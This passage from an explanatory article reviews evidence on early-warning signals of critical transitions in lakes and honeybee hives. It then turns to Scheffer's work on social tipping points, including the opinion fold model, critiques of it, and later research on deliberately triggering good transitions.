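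In 14 of the 16 series, at least one of the four indicators moved in the predicted direction, in some cases more than ten years ahead, but chance would produce about as many. Across all 64 combinations of indicator and series, 44 percent failed, close to the 50 percent expected from coin tosses. Autocorrelation and the ratio of slow to fast fluctuations rose in the same ten series, so the four indicators amount to roughly three separate measures. Three coin tosses produce at least one head in seven cases out of eight, or 14 out of 16. Only three of the 64 trends were significant in more than half of the comparisons with artificial series. All four indicators failed in Lake Veluwe, which the 2001 review used to illustrate hysteresis.

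Gsell and colleagues could not measure how often the signals give false alarms in stable lakes, because all five of their lakes had shifted. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) could measure this in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, because their plankton records from nine lakes included communities that had not shifted. Their study was a turning point because it tested whether the signals distinguish systems that shift from those that do not.

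O'Brien and colleagues first identified which abrupt changes were likely to be critical transitions. They looked for a jump over time, a matching jump in relation to environmental conditions, two clusters of values and signs of hysteresis. Only four of the 18 communities (one of plant plankton and one of animal plankton in each lake) qualified. The animal plankton of Lake Mendota did not, because it jumped over time but not in relation to its environment. They call this classification a "best guess" because the equations that govern a lake cannot be worked out from observations alone.

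They classified 44 series as leading up to a critical transition and 242 as not. They then estimated the probability that each method would classify a series correctly, where 0.5 is no better than chance. An expanding window, unlike a moving one, keeps all the earlier data as new measurements arrive. The brackets show 95 percent credible intervals.

| Method | Monthly data | Yearly data |
|---|---|---|
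| Several series combined, expanding window | 0.59 (0.38–0.77) | 0.71 (0.47–0.87) |
| Single series, expanding window | 0.57 (0.37–0.75) | 0.67 (0.45–0.84) |
| Single series, moving window | near 0.5 | 0.29 (0.14–0.51) |
| EWSNet, a machine-learning model | about 0.41 | about 0.41 |

Every interval in the table includes 0.5. The standard procedure, a moving window on a single series, did worst in the yearly data. A typical record covered 17 years, so half of it contained only about eight yearly values, too few to detect even the large rise in the lake model. The figures are a best case, because O'Brien and colleagues chose the filters that worked best for the communities that had shifted.

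EWSNet shows why a high detection rate can mislead. One version flagged 92 percent of the monthly series that led to a transition, but it also flagged 80 percent of those that did not. Among 44 series that led to a transition and 242 that did not, it would raise about 40 correct alarms and 194 false ones. About 17 percent of its alarms would be correct, only slightly more than the 15 percent expected from flagging series at random. When the researchers rescaled the data, the model missed 88 percent of the monthly series that led to a transition.

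The choice of measurements may explain part of the failure. O'Brien and colleagues used individual plankton genera to represent a whole lake, although some genera reflect slowing better than others. Identifying those genera requires a calibrated model of the lake, which most managers do not have. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that managers measure changes in stability directly, whether or not a critical transition is possible.

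### Honeybee hives

Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, separate three questions that earlier work often treated as one: whether a system can produce a signal at all, whether the available measurements can detect it, and whether detecting it helps to predict what happens next.

In models of honeybee colonies, as the death rate of foraging bees rises, the healthy colony shrinks steadily to zero and its recovery slows, although there is no fold. In simulations, one year of data gave no lasting significant signal of this slowing, however often the researchers sampled the colony. With longer records, a signal emerged after about 1,600 days, far longer than the seasonal changes a beekeeper has to deal with.

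Proverbio and colleagues tested the signals on temperatures recorded in ten Italian beehives in 2018. Five hives were infested with the parasitic mite *Varroa destructor* and eventually collapsed, while five treated hives stayed nearly free of mites and survived. Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the infested hives, as the theory predicts, but similar trends also appeared in the treated ones.

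They used a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve to measure how well each indicator separated the two groups. The curve plots the share of collapsing hives that the indicator correctly flags against the share of surviving hives that it wrongly flags, as the alarm threshold changes. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen collapsing hive scores higher than a randomly chosen surviving one. An area of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the indicator does no better than chance.

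| Indicator | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

A fall in mean temperature, an indicator that doesn't depend on the theory of critical transitions, did better than either standard signal. But the sample is too small to rank the indicators. With five hives in each group, chance alone gives the area under the curve a standard error of about 0.19, and every value in the table is within that distance of 0.5. Temperature is also an imperfect guide to the state of a colony, since in some hives it stayed stable while the number of bees declined.

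### Relative resilience and practical warnings

Defenders reply that critics expect the wrong thing from the signals. Scheffer and his colleagues never claimed to predict when a transition would happen, as Scheffer said in a 2008 news report, *'Calm before storm' may foreshadow climatic tipping point*. In *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* (2012), Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues suggested that the indicators could also rank patients or coral reefs by how close they are to a threshold. In a 2015 review, Dakos, Carpenter, van Nes and Scheffer presented the indicators as measures of relative resilience.

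The defenders' proposal to rank systems answers the complaint that the signals give no date, but it does not explain the results from lakes and hives. Those studies tested something close to ranking, which was whether the indicators could separate systems that shifted from systems that did not. Defenders can still argue that hive temperature or a single plankton genus is the wrong thing to measure. They may be right, but generic signals were appealing because they were supposed to work without detailed knowledge of the system.

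Detecting a loss of resilience in a slow system takes a long record, and human influence is changing the climate faster than some of its parts respond. Modern records may therefore be too short to reveal a loss of resilience in those parts, as van der Bolt, van Nes and Scheffer point out in *No warning for slow transitions* (2021).

In their review, *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) conclude that the signals are not yet an operational forecasting tool. They recommend treating the signals as probabilistic evidence of changing resilience, testing how much the results depend on the analyst's choices, and using the signals within broader monitoring programmes. They call the signals necessary but not sufficient, but "necessary" is too strong as a general rule, because they also describe models in which recovery speeds up before a transition.

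Whether such evidence is useful depends on the cost of acting on it. Proverbio and colleagues suggest that even an unreliable alert a month before a colony collapses could help a beekeeper take preventive action. Inspecting a hive or testing lake water more often is cheap enough to be worthwhile even if many of the alarms are false. Closing a fishery is too expensive for that, so a manager considering it would need to know the false-alarm rate for that kind of fishery. Estimating that rate requires records from fisheries that did not collapse.

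## From ecosystems to societies: the 2009 book and Scheffer's later work

A manager who decides to close a fishery still has to persuade the people who depend on it for a living. The two *Nature* reviews contain little about this step, but Scheffer covers it in *Critical Transitions in Nature and Society* (2009). He also makes the bolder claim that societies can lose resilience and tip much as lakes do, and that people could learn to trigger the transitions they want.

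The first of the book's three parts explains the theory, with the equations in an appendix. The second applies the theory to lakes, the climate, evolution, oceans, land ecosystems and finally humans. The third covers how to tell whether a system has alternative stable states and whether a threshold is near, and what to do about it. The chapter on humans fills 19 of the book's 384 pages, and its section on societies in crisis only about seven, going by the page numbers in the table of contents.

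### Why groups stick to old habits

The chapter on humans starts with cells and works up through minds and groups to whole societies. Scheffer and Westley (2007) had already compared these levels in *The Evolutionary Basis of Rigidity*. A cell that locks into one of two modes filters out noise and behaves consistently once a threshold is passed. They argued that people and groups benefit from fixed attitudes in much the same way, but adjust slowly when circumstances change.

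The argument is that people keep up a practice or belief because the rest of their group does, often long after it has stopped being useful. As circumstances change, the mismatch between the practice or belief and those circumstances grows, but the group doesn't adjust gradually. Eventually a small event can start a shift that spreads by itself, because each person who changes makes it easier for the next to do so.

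Scheffer had already published a mathematical version of this argument with the sociologist Frances Westley and the economist William Brock, in *Slow Response of Societies to New Problems* (2003). They wanted to explain why societies take so long to regulate activities that harm third parties, such as pollution. Their evidence for conformity included Solomon Asch's experiment from the 1950s, in which people had to pick the line that matched another in length. Participants made mistakes less than 1 percent of the time when working alone, but went along with the wrong answer in more than a third of cases when everyone else in the room was an accomplice who chose it.

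### A fold in public opinion

In the model each person is either active (+1), meaning in favour of action against a problem, or passive (−1). The average attitude A is the share of active people minus the share of passive ones, and it settles where

A = tanh((h + 2cA)/s)

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1 and is zero at zero. Half the perceived advantage of being active over being passive is h, which grows as people see the problem as more serious. The penalty for deviating from the group is c, and s measures how much individuals differ. A is the state variable and h is the control parameter. The feedback is the term 2cA, which discourages people from being active as long as most others are passive.

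The response folds only if 2c is greater than s, meaning that peer pressure outweighs individual differences. The table uses s = 1, in arbitrary units. The middle columns show strong peer pressure (c = 1), and the last column shows the same people under weak pressure (c = 0.1).

| Perceived advantage h | Active people in the passive state | Share that would tip the group | Active people under weak pressure |
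|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 4% | 37% | 65% |
| 0.50 | 10% | 21% | 77% |

At h = 0.50, about three-quarters of these people would be active if they decided mostly for themselves, yet under strong pressure only a tenth are. Anyone who could briefly raise the active share from 10 to 21 percent would prompt the rest to act, which is how Scheffer and colleagues explain the influence of charismatic or well-connected leaders. Without such a push, the passive state lasts until h reaches 0.53, when the active share jumps from 15 to 99 percent. It doesn't collapse until h drops below −0.53, when people see action as clearly not worth the trouble. The model therefore implies that societies are slow both to take up a problem and to drop it.

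Complex problems should make the hysteresis worse, because people who can't judge an issue for themselves rely more on what others think.

### Where the comparison with lakes is loose

Asch's experiment shows that the feedback exists, but not that it is strong enough to produce a fold. That depends on c and s, and Scheffer and colleagues didn't estimate either for any real society. They relied on *The Tipping Point*, a bestseller by the journalist Malcolm Gladwell, for the claim that public opinion jumps. As with lakes, a jump alone would not prove a fold. They acknowledge that if everyone changed their mind at the same level of severity, opinion would switch all at once without any peer pressure.

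The control parameter is also a problem, because it is partly a product of the system it is supposed to act on from outside. Nutrient loading comes from outside the lake, and the algae have no influence on how much fertiliser farmers use. But perceived severity depends on news coverage, lobbying and official reassurance, and an active public may get the problem regulated, which lowers h again.

The opinion model also describes a different kind of shift from the claim about collapsing societies. In the model, the sudden shift is beneficial because people finally act, whereas a collapse is the disaster that follows when they don't. To model a collapse, the state variable would have to be something like how well a whole society functions, which is far harder to define and measure than the turbidity of a lake.

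### From warning to policy

Public opinion is only one source of delay. Scheffer and colleagues divide the delay into a period when nobody has detected the problem, one when experts know about it but the public doesn't care, and one when most people want action but no regulation follows. The problem of hormone-disrupting chemicals went undetected for a long time because nobody had met one like it before.

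In their account, the length of the last period depends on who holds power and wealth. A central authority can act quickly once it is convinced, unless powerful people profit from the status quo. Delay is likely to be worst where resources are unequal and nobody is in charge, as with global warming. A small group that profits from pollution can also organise more easily than the large, scattered public that suffers from it. The book's chapter on science and policy covers the same collective-action problem, in which everyone would gain from a solution but anyone who acts alone loses out.

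These delays matter most when the environment itself has a fold. People who judge a lake by its water see little reason to worry until it has tipped, so h stays low until then.

This is a strong argument for early-warning signals, since a credible warning could raise h before any damage is visible. But Scheffer and colleagues point out that activists who raise false alarms have less credibility the next time. False alarms were common in the lake studies, so a warning system would require extra inspections and may also lose people's trust.

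### Promoting good transitions

In the book's third part, Scheffer discusses both preventing bad transitions and promoting good ones. He builds on the "shock therapy" for turbid lakes but pays more attention to timing. Managers can weaken the bad state first, or wait until something else does, and only then push the system out of it. In dry regions, for example, browsing animals eat the young trees that would keep the soil moist. A land manager can wait for an unusually wet El Niño year, when many seedlings sprout, and keep the animals out until the trees are established. Scheffer applies the same logic to microcredit, small loans meant to lift borrowers out of a poverty trap.

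The environmental historian John McNeill was not convinced that this would work on a larger scale. In his 2009 review in *American Scientist*, he pointed out that the regimes keenest on "big shifts", such as the Soviet Union and Mao's China, knew far too little about the likely results and used force when events disappointed them. He still thought the ambition was justified for nature, though less clearly for society, because people already cause large shifts in nature by accident. For example, they thinned the ozone layer for decades before anyone noticed.

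McNeill's main complaint about the chapter on humans was that Scheffer hardly tested his ideas against history. The chapter draws mostly on psychology, research on group dynamics, and popular authors such as Gladwell and Jared Diamond. Its only history is a few allusions, such as one to groupthink in Kennedy's cabinet during the Bay of Pigs crisis, and a paragraph on Diamond's view that the Greenland Norse disappeared because they would not adapt to a changing climate. Scheffer was also impressed by how well businesses avoid rigidity, but McNeill suspected that this impression came more from the celebratory tone of business books than from how businesses behave.

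McNeill also doubted that anyone could recognise a tipping point in a large system in time to act. Scientists knew far more about the climate in 2009 than in 1950, but they still could not say where its thresholds lay or what the alternative states would be. He expected the collective-action problem to block effective action until they could, and he thought most of the problem would remain even then. Experiments described in *Social tipping points and Earth systems dynamics* (2014) partly support him. Participants cooperated to avoid a dangerous threshold when they knew where it was, but were less inclined to cooperate when its position was uncertain.

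### When the system reads the forecast

Financial markets add a difficulty that lakes don't have. In their 2009 review, Scheffer and colleagues noted that when someone discovers a pattern that predicts prices, traders profit from it until it disappears. If a price rise today usually meant another rise tomorrow, traders who knew this would buy today, which would push the price up at once and leave nothing to gain tomorrow. That pattern is a form of autocorrelation, the standard sign of slow recovery, so trading would remove this warning sign from prices.

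The evidence the review collected from finance is mixed, as this would suggest. Some market upheavals follow larger price swings and others follow unusual calm. Returns on different stocks become more alike in a falling market, which may be a warning or just part of the fall. As with the sediments of Lake Erhai, analysts would have to decide in advance which change to expect.

A forecast can also change the event it predicts. A depositor who hears that a bank is close to failing has good reason to withdraw money, which brings the failure closer. *Social tipping points and Earth systems dynamics* makes the general point that knowledge of a tipping point may affect how a financial crisis unfolds without making it more predictable.

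The same paper warns against applying the indicators to societies without adjustment. Researchers had found rising variance and autocorrelation in Twitter activity before Halloween and Christmas, but people tweet more about holidays because they know the date. Conversely, the number of English banks had grown by about 2.7 percent a year for over 150 years, then started a two-century decline in 1810, apparently with no warning signal. But the number of banks did not jump to a new level, so the turn may not have been a critical transition, in which case the theory would predict no signal.

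As an alternative, the paper recommends studying who influences whom, and how many of a person's contacts have to change before that person does. This would replace the single average in the opinion model with a network of individuals. The network can be used to identify groups in which a change is likely to spread, but not to predict when one will start.

### Tipping Out of Trouble

In *Tipping Out of Trouble* (April 2026), Scheffer turns to the history that McNeill had found missing. He traces how people suddenly abandoned long-standing practices such as the slave trade and the binding of girls' feet in China, and how whole civilisations collapsed and made way for something new. He considers a dark future plausible but not yet inevitable, and offers a way to steer from collapse towards renewal. The reviewer for the German science magazine Spektrum was more easily persuaded than McNeill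 had been, and credited Scheffer with showing that a small nudge can sometimes improve things, even on a large scale.

Foot-binding would suit the opinion model well if families kept the custom mainly because other families did. A family that stopped alone might have harmed its daughter's chances of marriage, but nobody would have lost anything if families had stopped together. The slave trade fits less well. Governments banned it and enforced the ban against people who still profited, and a ban can end a practice abruptly without any fold. Public opinion may have tipped before the law changed, but showing that would take evidence about opinion as well as the date the trade ended.

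Histories of sudden change have the same selection problem as the early-warning studies. To learn whether a small push is usually enough, a historian would also need to study customs that survived equally strong attacks by reformers.

### Tipping on purpose

Other researchers and organisations have taken up the idea of triggering good transitions. Morrison (2026), in *The new tipping points playbook*, reports that the University of Exeter and the Earthshot Prize, an environmental award, have identified 51 solutions that could set off rapid change. The Earthshot Prize's *Positive Tipping Points* proposes a harder test than whether a solution works: "Can this solution trigger exponential, self-propelling change at scale?" It gives solar power and electric cars as examples of tipping already under way in leading markets. Costs that fall as production grows are a real feedback, but exponential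 growth doesn't require a threshold, and a technology can spread quickly without the change being irreversible.

In the *PLOS Climate* essay *What comes after social tipping?*, Montfort (2026) argues that societies rarely settle into a single stable state after tipping. Old and new behaviour often coexist, sometimes in different places, and people may return to their old habits. The 2003 model can't represent this coexistence because everyone in it responds to the same average. An average of zero could mean that half the people in every town are active, or that everyone is active in half the towns and nobody in the others, and these situations call for different policies.

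The return to old habits is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes a single push will produce lasting change. Hysteresis should keep people in a new state once they reach it, so if they slip back easily, the feedback was probably too weak or the conditions changed again. Montfort therefore recommends building infrastructure that locks in the new technology, combining changes in social norms with the adoption of mutually supporting technologies, and working through people who connect adopters with those who have not yet changed.

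In November 2026, the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *New ERC-funded project with Centre contributions will investigate societal tipping points* (2026) announced a European Research Council grant of almost 10 million euros for Scheffer's next project, GROUNDSWELL, led jointly by researchers at Exeter, Wageningen, Princeton and the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. Scheffer leads the Wageningen part, and Westley is also involved. The team wants to find out how societal tipping occurs and whether it could bring the Earth back within safe environmental limits. Carl Folke, a team member who also co-wrote the 2001 review, hopes to learn "if and how" people can deliberately create the momentum for such a change. The project has no results yet.
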